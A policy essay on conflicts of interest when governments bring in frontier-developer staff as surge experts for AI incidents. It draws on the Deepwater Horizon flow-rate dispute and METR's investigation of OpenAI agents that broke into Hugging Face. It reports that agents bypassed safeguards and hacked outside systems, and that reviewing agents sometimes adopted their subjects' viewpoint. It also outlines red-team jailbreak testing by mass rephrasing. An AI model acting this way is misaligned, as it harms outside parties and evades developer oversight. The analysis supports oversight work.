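# Conflicts of interest when governments borrow AI crisis experts from frontier developers

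## Why governments borrow crisis experts from AI developers

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When one of their models fails badly in public use, a government may have only days to find the cause and respond. Most of the people who could help are current or former employees of the developer, or work for a competitor. The government can bring some of them in as surge experts, specialists who join it temporarily to help with an incident. Many of them own shares in the company whose model they would examine, or depend on that company in some other way, so they bring conflicts of interest into the government's work.

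Governments faced two AI emergencies in the autumn of 2026. In September news broke that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. On 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, 2026).

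### What an AI institute does

A government will look for expertise first at its own AI institute, a technical body that tests advanced AI models. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

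Both institutes measure what a model can do, above all whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. They also test whether its safeguards hold. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how this testing is done by AISI's red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The testers ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions. If it refuses, they use an algorithm to send it thousands of versions of the request until one works. The team took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. It passes its results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness.

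All this depends on the developers' cooperation. AISI has no regulatory power, and CAISSI's duties include making "voluntary agreements" with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

It is less clear how much the institutes know about the way companies build the models. The AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models. Both could be true if developers explain their general approach but withhold the details. That may be enough for routine testing, since a tester can learn a lot from a model's answers alone. Someone who has to explain why a model suddenly began to misbehave is more likely to need the details.

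### Why a small institute runs out of specialists

The US institute began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early in President Trump's second term, and had been renamed again by October 2026. It has very little money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would give it $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. At a hearing in July, he pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an open-source AI company.

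Britain's AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Press comparisons with its US counterpart, CAISI, differ, mostly because they count the American money differently. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (AP, 2026) puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (Transformer, July 2026) includes half of a $10 million federal loan in the US total, bringing it to about $15 million, and gives AISI almost six times as much funding. It also gives AISI more than three times as many staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people. The gap will probably widen, because the UK Budget of October 2026 added £120 million for AISI. The Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which *Budget comments* (Professional Security, 2026) describes as a body to investigate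 and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents.

CAISSI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*. In June administration officials had told the unit to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. AP reported on 8 November that the unit's officials had been asked to report informally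 to a White House office and that the unit still had no permanent director. This matters for surge experts because it may not be obvious who at CAISSI decides what a borrowed engineer may work on.

AISI also changed its leaders in those months, but more quietly. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and a former head of OpenAI's governance team, gave up her full-time post at the end of September and became Vice-Chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the institute's Directors when they wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), published on 30 November.

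Even the larger institute would have few people to spare once an incident begins, because its staff already have other work. AISI lists seven examples of its research areas, from cyber misuse to the control of misaligned systems. If its technical staff were divided evenly among them, each area would have about fifteen people, enough for five at a time in a response that ran day and night in three shifts. On 30 November, the government announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and it offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other countries. In the same announcement, the Prime Minister said that the speed and nature of a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested the use of AI tools, and he asked the department for a review led by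 experts.

Ordinary recruitment is too slow to fill the gap. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 job notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists six selection stages, including a take-home test and four interviews, followed by security clearance. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and the New York Times found that many of the staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress that the US government faced similar problems. His answer was to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", short spells in government between jobs in industry.

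The institutes have relied on industry from the start. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer identified in July as CAISSI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A rule against anyone who has worked at a frontier developer would therefore exclude some of the government's own senior staff as well as surge experts.

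### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual way of thinking about these ties comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, set it out in "Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest", a 1993 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A professional's primary interest is what they are there to serve. For a doctor, that is the patient's health; for a surge expert, it would be a correct diagnosis and public safety. A secondary interest is something else the person cares about, such as income, reputation or loyalty to old colleagues. Thompson did not think secondary interests were improper in themselves. It is not wrong for engineers to own shares or like their former team. The problem is that these interests might influence a judgement in which they should carry little or no weight.

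The US Institute of Medicine, an advisory body on health, built on this in its 2009 report *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*. It defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement or actions regarding a primary interest.

Under that definition, a conflict of interest is a risk created by the expert's situation, so an official can identify it before the expert has done anything and without guessing at the expert's motives. An honest engineer with a million dollars in the developer's shares has a conflict of interest, and saying so does not accuse her of wrongdoing. Corruption depends on conduct, and would begin if she used her public role for private gain, for instance by burying a finding to protect the share price.

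Officials also distinguish between actual, potential and perceived conflicts. The shareholder has an actual conflict once she starts to investigate the company. If she works at the institute on something unrelated, her conflict is potential, because it would become actual if her duties changed. If she sold all her shares last year and has no other tie to the company, but newspapers still call her an investor, the conflict is only perceived, though people may still reject her findings because of it. Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, the risk of bias is itself the conflict, so people misuse "potential" when they apply it, as they often do, to a conflict that has not yet led to visible bias.

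Governments have three main tools for dealing with a known conflict of interest. Recusal means staying out of specified matters. A waiver is a formal decision that lets a person work on a matter despite a financial interest in it. Divestiture means selling or giving up an asset to remove the conflict.

Divestiture can be expensive. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. By May 2026, when Hogarth spoke to the New York Times, a valuation of $900 billion seemed possible. He thought he had made the right choice, but his role would last several years, and selling such a stake would be a lot to ask of someone who is coming for three weeks.

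### An invented incident with four candidates

In this invented case, Developer A's flagship model is failing in public use, and nobody outside the company knows why. The AI institute has to find the fault and advise ministers on whether A should withdraw the model. Its staff cannot do this alone, and four people with the right skills are available.

The first candidate is a secondee, a surge expert who remains employed by a company while working for government. She is on unpaid leave from A and has 4,000 restricted stock units (RSUs). An RSU is a promise of company shares that vest, or become the employee's own, on later dates if stated conditions are met. None of hers have vested. The second is an alumna, or former employee, of A who left eight months ago and kept her vested shares. The third works for B, a rival developer. The fourth is an academic whose research A supports. A's shares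 are worth $250 each.

| Candidate (invented) | Tie | Value | Loss if A's share price falls 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondee from A | 4,000 unvested RSUs in A | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Alumna of A | 2,000 vested shares in A | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Employee of rival B | Shares in B | $800,000 | None directly; B's shares could move either way |
| Academic | Research grant and free computing from A | $200,000, plus the computing | None directly |

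A public finding that A's model is unsafe could plausibly cause a 20% fall, and the expert would then lose money because of their own report. The $200,000 loss is slightly more than a year's pay at the top of AISI's scale, which the New York Times converts to about $195,000.

The share price is only part of her exposure. If her RSUs vest only while A employs her, as is common, losing her job would cost her the whole million. The alumna already owns her shares, so she could lose money if the price fell, but she has nothing to fear from her old employer. The rival's employee might gain if A's customers moved to B, or lose if investors became wary of all AI companies at once. The academic has no shares but still has a reason to stay on good terms with A, because the next grant depends on it. Governments have the same reason to stay on good terms with developers. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026)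 reports that the UK's new biosecurity programme is to get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic.

If the institute turns all four away, it will avoid conflicted experts but may have nobody who can diagnose the fault. Ministers would then have to rely on the explanation given by A, which has the most to lose. If the institute lets all four in without conditions, it may get a diagnosis that nobody can trust. Some of them have reasons to go easy on A and one may have a reason to be hard on it, and an outsider could not tell whether those reasons had shaped the result. Even a correct diagnosis might then fail to persuade the people who have to act on it.

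## Which questions only the developer's people can answer

The institute can accept some of the four candidates and reject others. "What went wrong with A's model?" covers several questions, and only some of them need people from A. The institute should separate these questions first, before it looks at CVs or shareholdings, because each question an outsider can answer is one less reason to borrow someone with a stake in the result.

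Insiders are most needed for questions about how the model was built. Developers publish little about their training data, and a team makes many small design choices that nobody writes down. If A's engineers dropped a filter in March because it slowed a training run, someone's memory may be the only record. A can copy its internal logs and hand them over, but whoever reads them needs to know what they leave out, and usually has to ask the people who set them up.

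Inside knowledge also goes out of date. The alumna left A eight months ago, so she may know why the team designed the model as it did, but she cannot know what the team changed last month. The secondee probably knows that. The engineer from B knows neither, but could perhaps judge whether A's explanation is technically plausible.

Outsiders can do much more to investigate the model's behaviour. Anyone with enough access can send it thousands of prompts and count the failures. The harm happens outside the company, so the victims have their own evidence. Outsiders can also test a fix without knowing how A made it, if they have the repaired model and enough time to try to break it.

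| Question | Access needed | Possible sources | What their independence rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model do wrong, and how often? | The model as the public uses it, and ideally a version without the outer safeguards | AI institute, evaluation non-profits, academics | Other people can repeat the tests |
| Who has suffered harm, and how much? | Victims' records and reports | Regulators, security firms, the victims | The evidence never passed through the developer |
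| What happened inside the developer's systems? | Complete logs, and someone who knows how the company collected them | Developer's engineers to explain, outsiders to read | Outsiders can check that the logs are complete |
| What in the training caused the fault? | Training data, training records and earlier versions of the model | Current staff; recent alumni for older decisions | Very little, unless an outsider can reproduce the fault |
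| Why did the developer build it this way? | People who were there, and their messages at the time | Current staff and alumni | Separate accounts from people with different ties agree |
| Does the fix work? | The model before and after the repair | AI institute, evaluation non-profits, public laboratories | The developer neither chooses the tests nor sees them in advance |

Answering most of the questions in the table requires access that only the developer can give, and a government will get it sooner if it has arranged it by contract in advance. The table leaves out whether A should withdraw the model because that is a decision for ministers, however much they rely on experts for the facts.

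### How the US government replaced BP's figure

A government has replaced a company's technical account during an emergency before. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and left BP's Macondo well leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico, about 1,500 metres below the surface. BP operated the well and controlled the underwater cameras. It also had a large financial interest in how much oil was escaping, because US law set penalties of up to $1,100 per barrel spilled, or $4,300 if a court found gross negligence.

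The first official figure for the spill, on 24 April, was 1,000 barrels a day. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a staff paper from the national commission that later investigated the spill, concluded that this figure apparently came from BP without supporting documents. Four days later officials raised it to 5,000, which remained the official figure for a month. They relied on a one-page note from a government scientist, who had made a rough visual estimate and warned that it was very uncertain.

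BP publicly defended 5,000 barrels a day as a reasonable estimate of the flow, while also arguing that nobody could measure it accurately and that the number did not matter for the response. Its own files held much higher figures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later accused BP of misleading investors, citing internal data that put the possible flow as high as 146,000 barrels a day. BP paid $525 million to settle that case and pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over the flow rate.

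The flow rate mattered for the response. In late May BP tried to plug the well by pumping heavy mud into it, but this failed. Evidence in the later court cases showed that BP's engineers doubted the method could work if the flow was above about 15,000 barrels a day.

By then outsiders were making their own estimates. BP released a short video of the leak on 12 May, and Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University, used it to calculate a flow of about 70,000 barrels a day, give or take 20%. On 19 May the federal incident command set up the Flow Rate Technical Group under Marcia McNutt, director of the US Geological Survey. Its members came from federal agencies, universities and national laboratories.

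The group's teams estimated the flow of oil in different ways. One team tracked swirls of oil from frame to frame of the video to get the plume's speed, multiplied that by the plume's cross-section to get a volume, and subtracted the share that was gas. Another measured the oil on the sea surface from a NASA aircraft, then added an allowance for oil that had evaporated or dispersed and oil that crews had skimmed or burned. Researchers from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution measured the plume with sonar. Others modelled the reservoir and the pipes, for which they needed BP's data. In July BP fitted a tight cap to the well, and government scientists calculated the flow from the pressure as the valves closed.

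| Date in 2010 | Official estimate, barrels a day |
|---|---|
| 24 April | 1,000 |
| 28 April | 5,000 |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 19,000 |
| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 |
| 2 August | 62,000 at the start, falling to 53,000 by mid-July |

The final estimate was a total of 4.9 million barrels, plus or minus about 10%. McNutt and colleagues' *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (2012) found that the evidence as a whole supported a flow of roughly 50,000 to 70,000 barrels a day. BP disputed the total in court, and in 2015 a federal judge put it at 4 million barrels. That is still about nine times what a flow of 5,000 barrels a day would have released.

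The group took eight days to publish a figure at least twice as high as the official one, and 27 days to publish a range close to its final answer. The government had taken longer than that, 29 days, to set the group up. But the group's first figure was still too low by a factor of three or more, partly because the video team had offered some numbers as a minimum and officials announced them as a range. Ministers who get an independent answer in the first two weeks should expect it to change.

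Outsiders were also well placed to measure the flow rate, because the oil left the well and a camera, a sonar and an aeroplane could each measure it separately. Finding out why the well had blown out was much harder, and the national commission did not report on that until January 2011, after questioning people from BP and its contractors. Similarly, outsiders could more easily measure how often Developer A's model fails than find out what in its training made it fail.

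### Six days inside OpenAI

The nearest AI precedent is the outside investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the same report as METR's.

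OpenAI brought in the investigators and agreed the terms with METR on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions the investigators could answer, which covered the models involved, their instructions, what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

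METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. It valued that use at about $400,000, which equals 4% of the US institute's annual budget, for six days of work by three people. The cost was high because the investigators had more than a thousand records of agents at work, many far too long for a person to read, and gave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that they made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing.

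The original plan was for the investigators to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts, asked for more and got about 200. They submitted a first draft on 1 August, three days after the agreement, and noted in it that they could not draw confident conclusions. On a second visit, they took a random sample of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript each one came from. They could trace three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and found that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators for a third visit and gave them a set of transcripts that covered just over 90% of that activity.

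The investigators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for it, and they relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to understand what they received.

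OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and it limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty. It also commented on successive drafts, and in response METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places. METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of the work, and the report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI's review also affected the timing. Its last edits arrived on 24 August, and the report came out two days later, on the same day as OpenAI's own.

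METR openly acknowledged a remaining tie to OpenAI. It depends on good relations with developers, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. METR said this had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. Readers cannot measure the effect. Although METR was not paid, its dependence on developers is a conflict of interest under the definition in the previous section.

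METR had agreed not to investigate the causes in training, so that work was left to OpenAI. The company traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI found evidence that its own training may have contributed. Such an admission is easier to believe than an excuse, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* does mention other outside help, including the security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI hired to validate key findings.

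### Would outsiders misread the system?

A developer may object that people who did not build a system will misunderstand it, and that a confident wrong diagnosis during a crisis is worse than a slow one. The METR investigation gives this some support. During their first two visits, the investigators thought a recurring word in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase, and they learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. They also spent most of their time working with transcripts that left out most of the attack. If they had been given only the original two days, they would have missed much of what they eventually reported.

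But the investigators found the more serious problem, the missing transcripts, with a sampling check that needed no inside knowledge. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times and tested their estimates by asking OpenAI for the true times of twenty actions. Most of the estimates were right to within a few minutes. OpenAI's staff answered questions and found data without having to join the team.

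The Deepwater Horizon spill weakens the objection further. BP had the experts and the data, and its internal estimates included figures far above 5,000 barrels a day, but the public still got the lower number. An insider's better understanding helps a government only if it reaches officials, and an employer with billions of dollars at stake may prevent that.

The objection is therefore strong for questions about training and about how to read the logs, and fairly weak for questions about the model's behaviour and the harm. Even where it is strong, the government may need the insider only as a witness. Outsiders can question A's engineers, check the answers against the data and write the findings themselves. If A's engineers are too busy to answer, or A tells them not to, this approach fails and a surge expert from inside the company becomes much more valuable.

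### Where else to find expertise

The institute can try several other sources before it borrows anyone from A. The times in this table are rough judgements and assume the developer cooperates.

| Source | How soon they can start | Access | Ties that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent institute staff | The same day | Whatever developers have agreed to give the institute | Past and possible future employers; the institute's need for cooperation |
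| Experts on retainer | A day or two, if their checks are up to date | The same as staff, once the contract takes effect | Other clients; shares bought since the last declaration |
| Academics | Days to weeks | Little of their own | Grants, free computing, jobs for their students |
| Evaluation non-profits | Days, or less if they already work with the developer | Sometimes better than the government's | Developers' goodwill, free use of models, donors |
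| Public laboratories | Days to weeks | Secure computers and cleared staff; access to the developer still to arrange | Research agreements with developers |

Permanent staff are the best choice, but a large incident will need more of them than the government has. The easiest way to add to them is to keep outside experts on retainer. The government can then finish the slow work of vetting and contracts before an incident, and it has the experts' ties on file before anyone knows which company will have the emergency. The EU has a standing scientific panel of independent experts on a similar principle. However, declarations go out of date, and a consultant who had no AI clients in January may have two by June.

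Academics did well in 2010 because they could work from a video. In an AI incident they can test a public model straight away, but they depend on the government or the developer for anything more. Public laboratories have the computers and security clearances that most universities lack. In 2010, the US national laboratories supplied some of the best late evidence on the flow rate. But they also have ties to developers. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

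Evaluation non-profits are the hardest to judge, because the relationship that gives them access to a developer also creates their ties to it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike those inspectors, who have legal authority, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

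How much an evaluator can publish also depends on the terms of the project. METR spent 11 weeks on an earlier assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (post reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

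METR still published a disagreement with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government in the same arrangement might see the redacted evidence, which would make METR's work much more useful to it than to the public.

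Evaluators differ on whether to take developers' money. METR refuses it, and also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as they do in older industries. Under either policy, evaluators still need developers to give them access. METR also lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders, so it would be an awkward choice to examine whether that institute had missed a warning. A non-profit that works with several developers may also avoid ranking them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mentions an effort not to invite salient comparisons between companies, but ministers may want such a comparison if they have to decide whether B's model is likely to fail in the same way.

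In the invented case, the institute could measure the failures with its own testers and ask a non-profit to attack the fix. It would still need someone to explain what A changed in training before the failures began, and where to find the logs. If A trained the failing version in the past eight months, the alumna cannot help with that. Of the four, only the secondee can, and the secondee has $1,000,000 in unvested RSUs that depend on A.

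## What to ask each expert before the work starts

An official can learn most of what matters about a candidate's ties in a conversation of about an hour. The conversation should take place before anyone tells the candidate anything confidential about the incident, because a person who has learned a secret about A may no longer be free to sell A's shares. The usual paperwork is too slow for this, since new US officials who must file the confidential disclosure form, OGE Form 450, usually have 30 days to do so. Filers also list what they own but not how much it is worth.

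### Nine questions

The interview starts with money, because the candidate can usually back up those answers with documents the same day.

1. Do you own shares or options in any AI developer, or has one promised you any? Include companies that own part of a developer, and give the number of shares.
2. Does a developer still pay you anything, including health insurance or pension contributions?
3. Can you go back to a job at a developer afterwards, and on what conditions?
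4. Have you talked to a developer about a job in the past year, or do you expect an offer?
5. Would your partner, your children or anyone else whose finances you share answer yes to any of the questions so far?
6. Has a developer given you or your laboratory grants, free computing or early access to its models?
7. Did you design, build, test or approve any part of the system that is failing?
8. Are you in a legal dispute with a developer, or have you made a formal complaint about one?
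9. Have you promised a company to keep anything secret, or not to criticise it?

For the last question, the candidate only has to say that the promise exists and, if possible, show its wording. The official should also ask her to report any change in her answers, since she could get a job offer in the second week of work.

The questions cover any developer because people move between them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI in September 2026, after four months there and two months before his first equity would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. But he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. If a government had asked him to examine an Anthropic model, a form that covered only Anthropic would have missed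 his stake in its rival. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had also written that neither company was acting responsibly, a view that questions about money would not reveal.

### How developer equity works

The first question usually takes the longest because developers pay their staff partly in equity, and the form of that equity determines whether a person can get rid of it before the work starts.

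| Form | What the person has | When they can sell |
|---|---|---|
| Vested shares | Shares they own | In a listed company, when its trading rules and any lock-up allow; in a private one, usually only in a sale the company runs |
| Options | A right to buy shares at a fixed price | After the option vests and they have bought the shares |
| RSUs that depend on service | A promise of shares if they stay long enough | After vesting, on the same terms as other shares |
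| RSUs that also need a listing | A promise of shares if they stay long enough and the company lists | After both have happened and any lock-up allows |

An option is worth the difference between its fixed price and the market price. A's shares are worth $250 in the invented case, so an option to buy at $200 is worth $50 if its holder uses it now. A 20% fall in the share price would reduce that to zero. An option to buy at $3 would lose only about a fifth of its value, so the official needs to know the fixed price as well as the number of options. Early employees often have options with very low fixed prices. The average fixed price of Anthropic's outstanding options was $2.89 in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), and five months later the company sold its shares to the public at $83.

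Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units required four years of service, and none could vest until the company's registration for a stock-market listing took effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The listing has now met the second condition, but most of the staff are too new to have fully met the first. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, so more than four in five had been there for less than two years and could have earned at most about half of a four-year award. An employee cannot sell unvested units and can only give them up, usually by resigning.

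Private developers sometimes run share sales so that staff can sell their equity for cash. IBTimes UK reported that current and former employees and other selected shareholders sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each in Anthropic's April 2026 sale. A candidate from a private developer may be waiting for the next sale, and a damaging report could delay it or lower the share price.

A lock-up stops insiders from selling shares for a fixed period after a listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* shows that Anthropic's lock-up covers former employees and consultants as well as current staff. It lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the co-founders and the largest shareholders, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,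 but has pared gains since* (2026).

IBTimes UK reports that staff can sell another 35% after the annual results for 2026, while Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says they can do so after the first quarterly results. These are probably the same announcement, because Anthropic had already published its third-quarter figures before it listed. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) also reports an earlier release, from 15 December, for holders of less than 0.5%. After the first two opportunities to sell, most employees will have to use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will then have to wait 60 days before the first sale, Mint reports.

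An Anthropic engineer who agreed in early December to help a government therefore could not sell most of her shares before starting. The official should ask her for her share statement and sale dates, because even careful press reports disagree.

The statement should show the number and class of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for employees to hold Class E shares, which carry a few voting rights but no right to any money. Dollar values also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's ordinary shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at about $97, so an employee's holding lost about an eighth of its value in a few hours.

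### Which developers are listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the amount raised at a record $81.3 billion. OpenAI is still private. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it would be ready to list in 2027 (TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026)), and on 1 December EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) narrowed this to the first half of the year. The developer xAI belongs to SpaceX (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)), which listed in June.

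| Developer | Status in early December 2026 | Other shares to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Amazon, Alphabet |
| OpenAI | Private; listing expected in the first half of 2027 | Microsoft, SoftBank |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, which is listed | Alphabet |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | SpaceX |
| Meta | Listed | None |

A candidate may own no Anthropic shares but a lot of Amazon shares. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing, The Tech Portal reports. Shares in these companies are a much weaker tie to Anthropic than shares in Anthropic itself. A 20% fall in Anthropic's price would probably reduce Amazon's value by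 only 1 or 2%, so someone with $100,000 in Amazon shares might lose $1,000 or $2,000. The official needs to know about such a holding to decide whether the law counts it as a financial interest.

### When the expert built the part that failed

Question 7 can matter more than all the questions about money. Suppose the secondee helped to plan the training run that made A's model fail. Investigators will want to know what she decided, what she knew at the time and whether anyone warned her. That makes her a witness, but the institute also wants her as an adviser. A finding that the run was badly planned would be a criticism of her own work, so she would have a reason to prefer another explanation even if she owned no shares.

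Courts usually separate the roles of factual witness and expert witness. A factual witness describes what she saw and did. An expert witness gives an opinion, and in the English civil courts her duty to the court overrides any duty to the people paying her. One person can sometimes serve as both, but her opinion carries less weight when it concerns her own decisions.

Her memory is also evidence, and joining the team could spoil it. Once she has read her colleagues' messages and heard the investigators' theories, she may find it hard to separate what she remembers from what she has learned since. Before the institute shows her anything, it should have people she won't work with take her account in writing. The same applies to the alumna if the investigation covers decisions made before she left.

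### What disclosure does to advice

An expert who has answered all nine questions honestly still has every conflict she has described, and disclosing them may even make her advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in "The Dirt on Coming Clean", a 2005 article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*. Some of their student participants estimated the value of the coins in a series of jars. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, and earned more if they were accurate. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, advised them by suggesting a figure.

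Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed high, which gave them a conflict of interest. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict.

| Average across the jars | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
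| Difference | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, and they marked the advice down by $6.02 instead of $3.35. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses still went up by $1.33. The researchers suggested that advisers may feel entitled to exaggerate once the other person has been warned, and may also exaggerate to make up for the scepticism they expect. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) raises the worry about entitlement in AI research, where companies fund much of the work.

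The same three researchers found a similar pattern in 2011 with estimates of house prices. In 2013 Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow her advice, because refusing it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

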